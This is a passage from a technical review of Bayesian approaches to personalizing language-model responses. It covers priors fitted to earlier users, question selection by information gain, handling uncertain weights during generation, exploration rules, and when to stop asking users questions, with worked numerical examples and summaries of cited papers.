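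Choosing questions adaptively was almost no better than choosing them at random. Bose and colleagues compared random selection with four adaptive rules, and used validation data to choose the rule for each dataset. Information gain was the best rule on only one of the four datasets. On the judge's raw 1-to-5 scale, random selection trailed the best rule by 0.01 on each dataset, which is no more than the variation between repeated trials. Averaged over the four datasets, random selection and information gain both scored 4.36. In a separate ablation, adaptive selection needed five questions to match what random selection reached with six.

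Part of the explanation may be how Pep computes information gain. With linear regression, it scores a question by the expected fall in the predictive variance of the other criteria. In the formula, this variance is the uncertainty about the regression coefficients, which were learned from earlier users, plus a noise term. The noise term represents how much people with the same answers still differ, and it stays the same however much the user has revealed. In the Gaussian example, the variance among people with the same answers fell from 1 to 0.68.

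The result also may not carry over to comparisons. A rating from 1 to 5 reveals a preference almost directly, and five ratings cover a third of the criteria. A choice between two responses yields at most one bit, and many pairs yield almost no information, so choosing the right pairs matters more. On the other hand, Pep's questions require criteria that a user can understand, and learned reward functions often have no clear meaning to ask about.

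### A distribution over earlier people

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, use the earlier users as the prior instead of the Gaussian. They asked 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens generated by language models. Two participants agreed on the better screen only 62% of the time. In a follow-up, people often named the same qualities, such as color theme or simplicity, but had different preferences about them.

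The method starts by giving each earlier participant an equal probability. Each time the new user judges a pair, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the participants whose judgments fit the answer. This is the calculation from the Ana and Ben example, with 19 candidates instead of two. The system chooses the next pair by computing the information gain about which earlier participant the new user resembles. To predict a choice between two unfamiliar screens, it finds the 100 most visually similar pairs in its data and combines the participants' judgments of them, weighting each participant's judgments by that participant's probability. The method uses no reward functions, so nobody needs to decide which qualities of a screen matter.

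Peng and colleagues tested this by treating each of the 20 participants in turn as the new user. The method predicted 61.12% of choices correctly before asking any questions and 62.05% after eight selected questions. Each person had 120 test pairs, so the eight answers added about one correct prediction per person. A general-purpose model of screen quality scored 56.46%, so more than 80% of the method's final advantage over that model existed before the new user answered any questions.

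After eight answers, the method also beat the best competing method, a visual recommendation model, by 2.24 points (95% interval 0.54 to 3.79). However, the competing methods learned from the same eight answers, and the system had chosen those questions to distinguish between earlier participants, which may have favored its own method. The offline test didn't include a version with random questions, so it cannot show whether choosing questions by information gain helped.

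Using Bayes' rule this way also assumes that the new user has the same weights as one of the earlier participants, and estimates the probability of each match. Someone who shares one participant's taste in layout and another's in color is best described by a blend of the two, but with enough answers, nearly all the probability would go to whichever participant fits slightly better. Eight answers are probably too few for this to do much harm, but a system that collected hundreds should estimate the blend directly.

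### VRF: from comparisons to weights in one pass

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* presents Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which stores information about the population in a neural network. The reward is still w·phi, with w on the simplex, but VRF calculates w without fitting a regression to each user's answers.

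A small network turns each of the user's comparisons into a Gaussian in a 64-dimensional space of preferences. VRF multiplies these Gaussians together, so their precisions add and the more confident ones count for more. Each basis reward has a Gaussian of its own in the same space, learned during training. VRF measures the distance from the user's Gaussian to each of these and gives nearby bases more weight. The measure is the squared Wasserstein distance, which for these Gaussians is

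(‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²) / 64,

where μ and σ are vectors of means and standard deviations, u is the user and k the basis. A softmax of the negative distances, divided by a temperature, gives w.

VRF represents its uncertainty about the user by σ_u, the width of the user's Gaussian. This width shrinks with every comparison, as it should, but a conflict between two comparisons has no effect on it. Suppose that along one dimension, two comparisons give Gaussians with means of 0 and 2 and variances of 1 and 0.25. The product of these Gaussians has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.2. If both means had been 2, the variance would still be 0.2. The paper presents a user with varied tastes as having a wider Gaussian than one with consistent tastes, but any such difference has to come from the widths for the individual comparisons, and the network encodes each comparison separately.

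VRF's training loss contains a second variance that is easy to confuse with this one. For a pair with feature difference z, it is

Σ w_k (z_k − w·z)²,

with the sum over the bases. This measures how much the bases disagree about the pair, given the current weights. A large value pulls the predicted probability toward one half and weakens the training signal from that pair. Suppose a system knows for certain that a user weighs conciseness and formality equally, so w = (0.5, 0.5). For the lease pair, with z = (0.5, −0.7), the loss variance is 0.36, while the posterior variance zᵀ Sigma z is zero. For a user whose estimated weights are (1, 0) after a single answer, the loss variance is zero, although the system still knows very little. A system that used the loss variance to choose questions would keep asking the first user about a trade-off it had already settled.

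VRF has no rule for choosing questions and takes the reference comparisons from the dataset as given. Its matching step produces a single weight vector rather than a distribution over w. A system could draw points from the user's Gaussian, match each one to the bases, and use the resulting weight vectors as posterior samples to estimate information gain. The paper does not try this, and the quality of the samples would be limited by the accuracy of σ_u.

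The table gives the accuracy for users who were not in the training data. For PersonalLLM, it uses the most diverse of the three versions. Each user supplied nine reference comparisons for PersonalLLM, 50 for the Reddit summaries, and an average of 9.6 for PRISM.

| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
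| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

VRF is ahead on all three, but with human raters its lead over the shared reward is only 1.4 to 2 points. LoRe's result on PRISM is also well short of the ten-point gain that its own paper reports there. The two tests used different reward networks and data splits, so neither is conclusive, but the lower result is another reason to doubt the ten-point gain. PReF did worst of the personalized methods on PersonalLLM, with 81.1%.

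VRF's lead over PAL, its closest competitor, was largest, at 1.9 points, with only one reference comparison from each PRISM user, which is when knowledge of other users should help most. VRF also calculates a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that run gradient descent take 83 to 114 milliseconds. This speed is useful for a service with a million users, but one person answering questions would not notice the difference.

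### The cost for unusual users

A prior fitted to earlier users speeds up learning for a new user who resembles them but slows it down for one who doesn't. Suppose the weight on some basis has mean 1 and variance 0.25 across earlier users, and a new user's weight is −1. The system asks about pairs that differ by 2 on that basis alone. At a weight of zero, each answer pulls the estimate with a force of 1, while the prior pulls it toward 1 with a force of 1/0.25 = 4. The estimate turns negative only when answers favoring a negative weight outnumber the others by at least five. This user gives such answers 88% of the time, so reaching that margin takes between six and seven questions on average, compared with between one and two under the prior N(0, 1).

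The prior also makes the system less likely to ask those questions. Under the prior, the user has an 84% chance of picking the first response, so a system that selects pairs by information gain will tend to choose pairs with less predictable answers. A user who answers ten questions spread over six bases may not get seven about the basis that matters.

Inferring preferences that a user was never asked about carries the same risk. If people who reject a conversational tone usually want formal definitions, a user who dislikes both may get the definitions anyway. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that Pep could rely too heavily on inferred preferences and recommend letting users correct them. Their test could not fully measure this problem because it left out criteria that fewer than three users held.

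The experiments offer some indirect evidence that too strong a prior can do harm. VRF's training includes a penalty that pulls each user's Gaussian toward the population, and accuracy on all three datasets fell when the researchers raised the penalty's strength from 0.001 to 0.1. In Shen and colleagues' simulations, an overly concentrated prior made the intervals too narrow. But the Pep, screen-design and VRF papers all report averages over users, with no separate results for the people furthest from the population's center.

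### Mixtures and heavier tails

One remedy is to add a broad component to the prior. If the system in the last example gives 90% of its prior probability to N(1, 0.25) and 10% to N(0, 1), three contrary answers in a row raise the broad component's share to 68%, because those answers are much less likely under the narrow component. The probability that the user's weight is negative is then 76%, compared with 35% under the narrow prior alone. The broad component does little harm for a typical user, because its share falls below 5% after three answers in the expected direction.

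*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) builds its prior from several Gaussians that describe recurring patterns among earlier users, plus a broad component, with equal variance in every direction, that reserves some probability for people unlike any of them. The system also runs a second learner that ignores earlier users. The learner with the population prior chooses the pairs only while it predicts earlier users' choices better than the second learner does. This check protects against a prior that is bad in general, but it cannot detect that a particular user is unusual, so the system relies on the broad component for that case.

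The paper's method for fitting the narrower components may have a weakness. It runs one logistic regression per component on the pooled comparisons, weighting each user by how well they fit the component, and uses the Laplace covariance as the component's spread. That covariance measures uncertainty about the component's center, so it shrinks as more people contribute answers, even if the people within the component differ a good deal. Unless something else keeps the components wide, the prior will become overconfident as the service grows.

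The evidence for mixture priors is inconsistent. Bose and colleagues tried a version of Pep that assigns each user to one of several types, and linear regression beat it on every dataset. Their types had no broad component, so this result is weak evidence about whether adding one would help with unusual users. VRF did better with a mixture. Its penalty pulls users toward a mixture of the basis Gaussians, and replacing that mixture with a single standard Gaussian lowered accuracy for new users from 95.1% to 91.4% on PersonalLLM and from 61.6% to 60.3% on PRISM. With no penalty, accuracy was 93.5% and 60.8%. The single-Gaussian prior was therefore worse than no prior on these two datasets, although it was slightly better on the Reddit summaries.

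A system can also change its training objective. *One Adapts to Any* gives more weight to users whose preferences are hardest for its model to learn, which should move the shared starting point closer to them and make it somewhat worse for users near the average. Using a default response until there is more evidence about the user limits the harm from a wrong guess, but it doesn't help the system reach the right one sooner. If none of the bases captures a user's taste, no prior over w can help.

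A prior with heavier tails is a simpler alternative to a mixture. A Gaussian prior pulls the estimate toward its mean with a strength proportional to the distance between them, while the pull of a single answer cannot exceed the length of z. A user far from the mean therefore needs many answers to hold the estimate there. With a Student's t prior, the pull weakens beyond a certain distance, so a few consistent answers can be enough. None of the three methods described in detail here uses a Student's t prior, and its effect on unusual users' answers remains to be tested. Both heavy tails and mixtures can give the posterior two peaks, one near the population and one near the user's answers. The Laplace approximation would describe only one of them, so a system with either kind of prior should sample the posterior instead.

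## Generating responses while the weights are still uncertain

A new user wants good responses before the system has finished learning their weights. The posterior over w is often still wide at that stage, but the system has to use it to produce a single response. If the goal is to maximize expected reward, the width of the posterior doesn't affect which response is best.

### Why only the posterior mean matters

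The reward w·phi(x, y) is linear in w, so its average over the posterior is

E[w·phi(x, y)] = w̄·phi(x, y),

where w̄ is the posterior mean. The response with the highest expected reward is therefore the one that would best suit a user whose weights were exactly w̄.

Suppose the system assigns equal probability to Ana's weights, (4, 1), and Ben's, (1, 3). Then w̄ = (2.5, 2), and lease answers A and B have expected rewards of 2.4 and 2.55. A compromise that scores 0.6 for conciseness and 0.7 for formality has a higher expected reward, 2.9, although Ana would still prefer A and Ben would still prefer B.

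The result also holds when the system has to stay close to the reference model, which is the language model before any personalization. Developers usually want this, because text that the model would rarely write is often bad in ways that phi does not measure. They subtract a charge of η × KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the expected reward. Here π is the personalized model, and the KL divergence measures how far its response probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The charge does not depend on w, so averaging over the posterior again leaves only w̄. The best policy is

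π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(w̄·phi(x, y) / η).

The system multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the response's estimated reward. When w̄ is zero, every factor is one, and the system responds as the reference model would. A prior centered on zero therefore means that the system starts with no personalization and adds more as evidence accumulates. If the prior is fitted to earlier users, w̄ starts at the population mean, so the system initially uses a shared reward.

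How fast personalization grows depends on the prior. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either lease answer, and η = 1. The table gives the probability that the personalized model writes A after Ana has picked A over B in a single comparison, and after she has picked A in eight of ten comparisons.

| Estimate of w | After one comparison | After ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, prior variance 1 | 58% | 70% |
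| Posterior peak, prior variance 50 (β = 0.02) | 93% | 80% |
| Fit with no prior or penalty | 100% | 80% |

Ana's true weights would give 79%. With the realistic prior, the system starts below this figure and rises toward it. An unregularized fit overshoots after a single answer because its estimate goes to infinity, and the penalty listed for PReF does little to prevent this. Using the posterior's mean instead of its peak does not help if the prior is too wide. With a prior variance of 50, the posterior mean gives 99% after one comparison.

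A system that uses posterior samples should average the rewards before taking the exponential. Averaging exp(w·phi/η) over the samples instead adds phiᵀ Sigma phi / (2η²) to the exponent when the posterior is Gaussian, which is an unintended bonus for responses whose rewards are uncertain. For a reward with mean 1 and variance 9, at η = 1, the bonus is 4.5 and raises the exponent from 1 to 5.5.

### Best-of-N selection loses the fallback

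The simplest way to steer a model toward a reward is best-of-N selection, which samples N responses from the reference model, computes phi for each, and returns the one with the highest w̄·phi. Guided decoding steers the model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each candidate token, it estimates the finished response's score on each basis, multiplies these estimates by w̄/η, and adds the total to the token's log-probability. Shenfeld and colleagues used best-of-N with ChatGPT-4 on their Attributes dataset and a guided-decoding method with a 7-billion-parameter model on PRISM.

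Best-of-N selects as aggressively after one answer as after fifty, because the length of w̄ never changes how candidates are ranked. If A and B were the only candidates, every cell in the table above would become 100%. Guided decoding keeps the fallback if it samples tokens, because a short w̄ hardly changes the token probabilities.

Best-of-N regains the fallback if the system picks response i with probability proportional to exp(w̄·phi(x, yᵢ)/η) instead of returning the top response. As N grows, this approaches the KL-regularized policy. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also treats alignment as sampling from a reward-weighted reference model. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which improves the approximation with more computation per prompt.

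### Beating a default response

Researchers usually report the win rate, meaning how often a judge prefers the personalized response to a default one. A policy that maximizes expected reward does not always maximize win rate.

Suppose one candidate's reward advantage over the default has mean 1 and variance 9, while another's is certain to be 0.8. The uncertain candidate has the higher expected reward, but it beats the default only about 62% of the time, compared with 69% for the certain one. A large advantage cannot raise the chance of winning above 100%, so the uncertain candidate's best outcomes do not make up for its bad ones.

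The first figure comes from the formula used earlier to approximate p̄, which is due to the physicist David MacKay. For an advantage with mean μ and variance s², it gives

P(win) ≈ sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)).

It works in three steps:

1. Replace the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve Φ(t√(π/8)), which has the same slope at zero.
2. Average this curve over the Gaussian. The result is another cumulative normal curve, stretched by √(1 + πs²/8).
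3. Change the stretched curve back into a sigmoid.

Here √(1 + 9π/8) is 2.13, and sigmoid(1/2.13) is 61.5%, close to the 61.3% from numerical integration. The certain candidate wins more often whenever the other's variance exceeds about 1.4. If the judge always picked the response with the higher reward, the gap would be larger, 63% against 100%.

To apply this to a candidate y and a default y₀, let d = phi(x, y) − phi(x, y₀). Then μ = w̄·d and s² = dᵀ Sigma d. The default wins half the time against a copy of itself, so a system that maximizes the win rate against the default returns the default only if no candidate has a positive expected advantage μ.

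VRF uses MacKay's formula in its training loss, so its results provide some evidence on whether such corrected probabilities are accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On PRISM, the error was 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for a shared reward model. On the Reddit summaries, VRF's error was lower with 100 training comparisons per user (7.6 against 13.5) but slightly higher with 150 (12.2 against 11.6). The improvements may have little to do with the correction, because VRF also personalizes its predictions. And as explained earlier, its variance measures disagreement between the bases instead of uncertainty about w.

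### When bad responses cost more than good ones gain

One strange response may lead a user to turn personalization off, while a slightly better response might go unnoticed. If losses count more than equal gains, even the expected value depends on the spread of the posterior.

The uncertain candidate gains 1.76 on average from the cases where it beats the default and loses 0.76 from the others, for a net advantage of 1. The certain candidate becomes the better choice once losses count 1.3 times as much as gains. If losses count more than 2.3 times as much, even the default is better than the uncertain candidate.

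A common way to build in this caution is a lower confidence bound,

w̄·d − κ √(dᵀ Sigma d),

where κ sets the strength of the caution. With κ = 1, the bounds are −2 for the uncertain candidate, 0.8 for the certain one, and 0 for the default. The system picks the response with the highest bound, which is the default if every other bound is negative. If κ equals the radius of PReF's confidence ellipsoid, the bound is the worst advantage for any weights inside it. PReF's theoretical radius is far too large for this purpose, because it would keep the system on the default almost indefinitely.

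The bound should use the difference from the default, as above, because adding a constant to phi for every response changes a bound computed from phi itself but not the user's choices. Suppose the weight on one basis has mean 1 and variance 1, the default scores 0 on it, and a candidate scores 1. With κ = 2, the bound computed from phi itself is 0 for the default and −1 for the candidate. Subtracting 1 from every score on the basis changes these bounds to −3 and 0, which reverses the ranking.

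*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that when best-of-N uses a lower confidence bound, the gap between the selected response and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The proof relies on a large-sample approximation, so it offers little assurance about a user who has given ten answers.

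### When the reward functions are wrong

The posterior over w is computed as if phi were exact. Once the system has learned with high confidence that a user likes concise responses, the variance along that direction is small, and best-of-N may choose a one-word reply because the conciseness basis gives it an extreme score. Caution about w cannot prevent this, because the error is in phi.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty for this problem. They trained a small network to predict the internal features of a reward model on ordinary responses, then subtracted a multiple of its squared prediction error from the reward. This penalizes unusual responses, because the network predicts their features poorly. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter model and checked whether the selected answer was correct. The table gives the percentage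 of correct answers when N, the number of answers sampled per question, is 512, with the best result at any N in brackets. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, MATH-500 harder ones, and BigBench-Hard a mixture of reasoning tasks. The penalty network saw only GSM8K questions in training.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
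| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

Selecting by reward alone got worse as N grew, and the penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. However, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two. The typical answer to a math problem is often right, but a person with unusual tastes wants atypical responses, which this penalty would discourage. A personalized system could reduce the problem by training the network on responses steered toward many different weight vectors. Yu and colleagues used a shared reward model, so their results are not evidence about personalization itself.

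### Responses that help the system learn

All the policies so far choose each response as if it were the last. A system that will serve the same user again may do better in the long run by sometimes choosing a response that reveals more about w.

Suppose a user's weight on conciseness has mean 1 and variance 0.1, and their weight on formality has mean 0 and variance 4. The system can write three responses besides the default. The table lists their features and rewards relative to the default. The last column gives the information gain, in nats, from having the user compare the response with the default.

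| Response | Conciseness, formality | Mean reward | Mean − one SD | Mean + one SD | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.32 | 0.01 |
| Terse and formal | 0.9, 1 | 0.90 | −1.12 | 2.92 | 0.22 |
| Terse and casual | 0.9, −1 | 0.90 | −1.12 | 2.92 | 0.22 |

Maximizing the posterior mean selects the terse response. This sacrifices no expected reward now but provides no information about the formality weight, so the system could keep sending the terse response indefinitely. If the formality weight were known, choosing the best of the three responses would give an average reward of 2.5 instead of 1. Maximizing the lower confidence bound also selects the terse response, and in general this rule provides the least information because it avoids the features with the most uncertain weights.

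Thompson sampling explores by acting on a random draw from the posterior:

1. At the start of a conversation, draw one weight vector w from the posterior.
2. Generate every response in the conversation as if w were the user's true weights.
3. Update the posterior with any comparisons the user makes, and draw again for the next conversation.

In the example, this selects the formal response 48% of the time, the casual one 48%, and the plain terse one 4%. The average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.90, a small loss in exchange for learning about formality. Drawing w once per conversation prevents the style from changing between messages, but a bad draw then affects the whole conversation. The usual argument for Thompson sampling is that it explores only where the result might help identify the best action. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of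 LLMs* (2025) repeats this argument from an earlier tutorial.

Optimism selects the response with the highest upper confidence bound, w̄·d + κ √(dᵀ Sigma d). With κ = 1, it picks either the formal or the casual response, with the same immediate loss of 0.1. It stops favoring a direction once the user's answers have reduced the variance in that direction. Because the second term grows with distance from the default, optimism tends to select extreme responses, where phi is least reliable.

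The system can also show a varied set of responses and let the user keep the one they like. Showing the formal and casual responses together gives 0.40 nats of information, more than any comparison with the default. If the user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the response they keep has an average reward of 2.4, even though they sometimes pick the worse one. However, the user has to spend time reading two responses.

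Exploration is worthwhile only if the system gets feedback. If the system sends a single unusual response and the user doesn't comment on it, the user gets less reward and the posterior doesn't change. When the system asks for a comparison, it can pair an exploratory response with the one it estimates to be best, so the user always has a safe choice.

With best-of-N, all these policies use the same N responses and the same phi values, and differ only in a quick scoring step. With guided decoding, the posterior mean and Thompson sampling are equally easy, since each uses one fixed weight vector for the whole response. Confidence bounds are harder because their square root does not split into per-token contributions. A practical solution is to generate a few responses with w̄ and several sampled weight vectors, then compute the bounds on the finished text.

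*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2025) applies optimism during decoding. The system generates two responses in parallel. At each token, one response follows the current reward estimate, while the other adds a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between the two responses' rewards. With a reward linear in w, the bonus would be proportional to √(dᵀV⁻¹d), where d is the difference in phi between the two partial responses and V is the sum of z zᵀ over earlier pairs. After the user picks a response, the system retrains its reward network. Once personalization ends, it drops the exploratory response and uses only the reward estimate. Qu and colleagues report that T-POP beat prompting, beam search and two other decoding methods with users simulated by GPT-4o. None of those baselines is T-POP without the bonus, so the comparison does not show whether optimism helped.

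### Experiments that compare the policies

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, whose mixture prior appeared in the previous section, makes the most direct comparison. In its simulation, a math tutor can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proof or worked example. Each student asks 24 questions, sees two answers to each, and picks one. Performance is measured by excess regret, which is the total amount by which both answers fall short of the student's best one, minus the part that no system could avoid because every system must show two different styles.

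The greedy rule shows the two styles with the highest mean reward. The lookahead rule shows a pair with a lower mean reward if learning which style the student prefers would reduce expected regret over that student's remaining questions. The table gives the total regret for 300 students, both when the system learned the population's preferences as it went and when it was given the preferences of every student type in advance.

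| Rule for choosing the two answers | Population learned | Population known |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | 971 | 955 |
| Greedy (posterior mean) | 976 | 962 |
| Optimism | 1,099 | 1,115 |
| Thompson sampling | 1,184 | 1,198 |

Random pairs scored 2,001. When the system had to learn the population, Thompson sampling had 21% more regret than the greedy rule, and optimism had 13% more. The difference between the greedy rule and lookahead was within the margin of error. On new students, the greedy rule was 3.9% worse than lookahead in one group, 1.4% better in another, and about equal in a third.

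The greedy rule probably did well because it always had to show two different styles, and the best two changed from question to question, so it explored even though it was not designed to. The measure also includes the full loss from every exploratory answer, which a test of the final response alone would leave out. The Thompson and optimistic rules in this table chose among clusters of earlier users, treating each cluster as a possible description of the student, so they did not fully explore the student's own weights.

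A baseline in the same paper, CoLSTIM, does explore an individual's weights. It chooses one answer by adding random noise to each style's estimated reward, and the other by using an upper confidence bound. When neither method used data from other students, CoLSTIM had 1% to 4% less regret than a greedy learner on the three groups of new students. The researchers tuned CoLSTIM over 64 settings, which may account for some of that small lead. In a separate numerical simulation, the tuning selected the smallest amount of noise tested.

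*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu et al., 2026) compares exploration rules by the quality of the final response. For each request, the system chose among 400 descriptions of how to respond to a particular user, and a simulated user compared ten pairs of responses. The paper's method, ID-TAP, pairs the current favorite with the challenger that has the lowest ratio of squared reward gap to expected information. This favors challengers that are nearly as good as the favorite or that are informative. After ten rounds, every method used the description with the highest estimated reward. The table averages the results over seven datasets. Text overlap measures similarity to a reference response, scaled so that the best method on each request gets 1.

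| Rule for choosing the challenger | Win rate against an unpersonalized response | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 78.9% | 0.852 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 79.3% | 0.837 |
| ID-TAP | 83.6% | 0.919 |

Optimism and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. ID-TAP's lead may not come entirely from its selection rule, because it also reuses answers from similar earlier requests, and the comparison does not include a greedy rule. The simulated users behind the overlap scores were so inconsistent that a response whose overlap with the reference was 0.1 higher won only 52% of comparisons. Ten answers therefore contained very little information. The win rates are more useful because they come from a separate simulation with a language model as the user.

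Theory also gives a reason to expect the greedy rule to do well. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, using the current reward estimate makes the total shortfall grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Earlier work had needed optimism or pessimism to get the same rate. The proof relies on the penalty keeping every possible best policy within a fixed factor of the reference model's probabilities, so the system never stops trying good responses. That factor can be large, though. If rewards span 5 units and η = 1, it can reach e⁵, or about 148. In the paper's experiments, greedy sampling performed statistically comparably to more elaborate methods, but those experiments used a reward shared by a whole population.

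For ordinary replies, the evidence favors using the posterior mean of the weights, with a realistic prior and a KL penalty. Exploration is easier to justify when the user is already comparing two responses, because one of them can still be the system's best guess. Support for lower confidence bounds comes from theory and from Yu and colleagues' tests of a shared reward. None of these experiments applied a lower confidence bound to an individual user's weights.

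## Asking only what would change the response, and when to stop

A system can determine which response is best even with little information about w. For example, if every available response is equally formal, uncertainty about the formality weight doesn't affect the choice, but a question that reduces that uncertainty still has positive information gain.

Suppose a user's weight on formality is either 0.5 or 6 and their weight on conciseness is either 0.8 or −0.8, with all four combinations equally likely. The system can choose from four responses: terse and formal, long and formal, terse and casual, and long and casual. Each response scores 1 or 0 on formality and 1 or 0 on conciseness. The two formal responses tie for the highest expected reward, 3.25.

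| Pair shown to the user | Information gain (nats) | Best response after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or casual, same length | 0.146 | Still a tie between the formal two | 0 |
| Terse or long, equally formal | 0.074 | Whichever formal response matches the answer | 0.15 |

The formality pair gives twice as much information as the conciseness pair, but the user likes formality at either weight, so no answer can make a casual response best. The answer to the conciseness pair would decide which of the tied responses is best.

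### The value of a question

The last column is the expected reward of the best response after the answer, minus that of the best response now:

value = Σ P(a) max w̄ₐ·phi(x, y) − max w̄·phi(x, y),

where the sum runs over the two answers, w̄ₐ is the posterior mean after answer a, and each maximum is over the available responses y. The value is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer. It is zero when the same response stays best whichever answer the user gives.

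The system should sometimes keep asking even when the next question has zero value on its own. Suppose the only responses are one terse and one long, and the weight on conciseness is 2 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%. If the user picks the long response, the mean weight falls from 1.6 to 0.2, so the terse response is still best and one question alone has no value. If the user picks the long response again, the mean falls to −1.4 and the long response becomes best. Two questions together are therefore worth 0.13, while knowing the weight exactly would be worth 0.2.

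### The best pair to recommend and the best pair to ask about

Computing this value takes more work than computing information gain, because the system has to find the best response after each possible answer to each pair. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) gives a shortcut for systems that show a user several products and ask which one they like best. The system can judge such a set as a recommendation, by the expected reward of the product the user picks, or as a question, by the expected reward of the best single product once the system knows the pick. Under fairly general assumptions, the same set is best for both purposes, so the system can find the best question by finding the best set to recommend.

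The proof for users who never make mistakes takes three steps:

1. Any set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation, because the system can always return the option the user picked.
2. Take any set and replace each option with the best response for a user who would pick that option. As a recommendation, the new set is worth at least as much as the old one was as a question, because the user can choose freely from it.
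3. If some set were a better question than the best recommendation set, the replacement in step 2 would turn it into a better recommendation than the best one, which is impossible.

The lease example shows both the result and its weakness. The user is equally likely to have Ana's weights or Ben's, and the system can write response A, response B or the compromise. The compromise has the highest expected reward, 2.9.

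| Pair | Reward of the user's pick, no mistakes | Best reward after the answer, no mistakes | Reward of the user's pick, Bradley-Terry | Best reward after the answer, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| A and compromise | 3.05 | 3.20 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| B and compromise | 3.05 | 3.20 | 2.85 | 2.90 |

If answers contain no mistakes, A and B are the best pair to recommend, and no other pair makes a better question. B and the compromise have the two highest expected rewards on their own, but they are a worse pair to recommend because neither suits Ana as well as A does. With Bradley-Terry noise, A and B are still the best pair for both purposes, but the value of asking falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The other two pairs then have no value as questions, because the compromise stays best after either answer.

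*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) shows that if users make mistakes at a constant rate, the best recommendation set is still the best question, provided the system may also choose a smaller set. With Bradley-Terry noise, the best recommendation set is only close to the best question. For pairs, the gap in value is at most 0.28 when rewards are on the scale of w·z. In the lease example, no question is worth more than 0.03, so even a worthless question would satisfy this bound.

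In one of their examples, with five products and heavy noise, the best pair to recommend was not the best question to ask. That pair was worth 0.005 as a question, while the best question was worth 0.020. The best question compared the two most extreme products, which makes sense because people answer more reliably when the options differ more.

The shortcut reduces the computation by a factor of the number of available responses. The replacement in step 2 also gives a language model a practical way to write a pair. The system starts with any two responses, works out the posterior mean after each possible answer, and generates the best response for each mean. It can repeat this until the pair stops changing. If both answers lead to the same response, the original question had no value for this prompt. Viappiani and Boutilier show that, without noise, hypothetical options never make a better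 question, so the system loses nothing by using only responses it could really give.

### UserAlign: the best response against its strongest rival

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, present UserAlign, which looks for the best response to a single prompt and decides for itself when to stop asking. It generates a fixed pool of responses and represents each by a vector phi. In most of the tests, phi is a general-purpose embedding with 64 or 512 numbers, with no reward functions learned from earlier users. Each round then has four steps:

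1. Find the w that best fits the answers so far, with its length limited to a maximum S, and call it ŵ.
2. Take the response with the highest ŵ·phi as the current best.
3. Search all the other responses, and all the weight vectors in a confidence set, for the combination that beats the current best by the most. That response is the strongest plausible rival, and the margin is the largest possible regret, meaning the most reward the user could lose if the system stopped now.
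4. If the largest regret is at most a threshold ε, return the current best. Otherwise, ask the user to compare it with the rival, and update the confidence set.

Even if the confidence set is wide in some direction, UserAlign does not ask about that direction when the uncertainty could not make another response better than the current best. Viappiani and Boutilier describe an older, related method, the current-solution strategy, which compares the option with the smallest worst-case regret against the option that would cause that regret.

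UserAlign has two guarantees, both for a version that treats answers as noisy. That version's confidence set contains every w of permitted length whose Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the best fit's by at most b. The value of b is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true weights in every round.

**The response is good enough.** With the same probability, the returned response is within ε of the best one in the pool. Questioning stops only when the largest regret over the set is at most ε, and the user's regret cannot exceed that maximum if the true weights are in the set. With ε = 0.5, a Bradley-Terry user would prefer the true best response to the returned one at most about 62% of the time.

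**The number of questions has an upper bound.** The bound grows roughly with the square of the pool size and with 1/ε². For 20 responses, 64 features, S = 3, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound in the proof exceeds a billion. It also depends on the smallest reward gap between two responses, and a positive gap would keep the bound finite when ε = 0. But the definition counts each pair in both orders, so the gap is never positive and the bound is infinite when ε = 0.

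The confidence set is also too cautious to be useful. Its allowance is

b = 10d log(e + St/(4d)) + 2(S + e − 2) log(1/δ),

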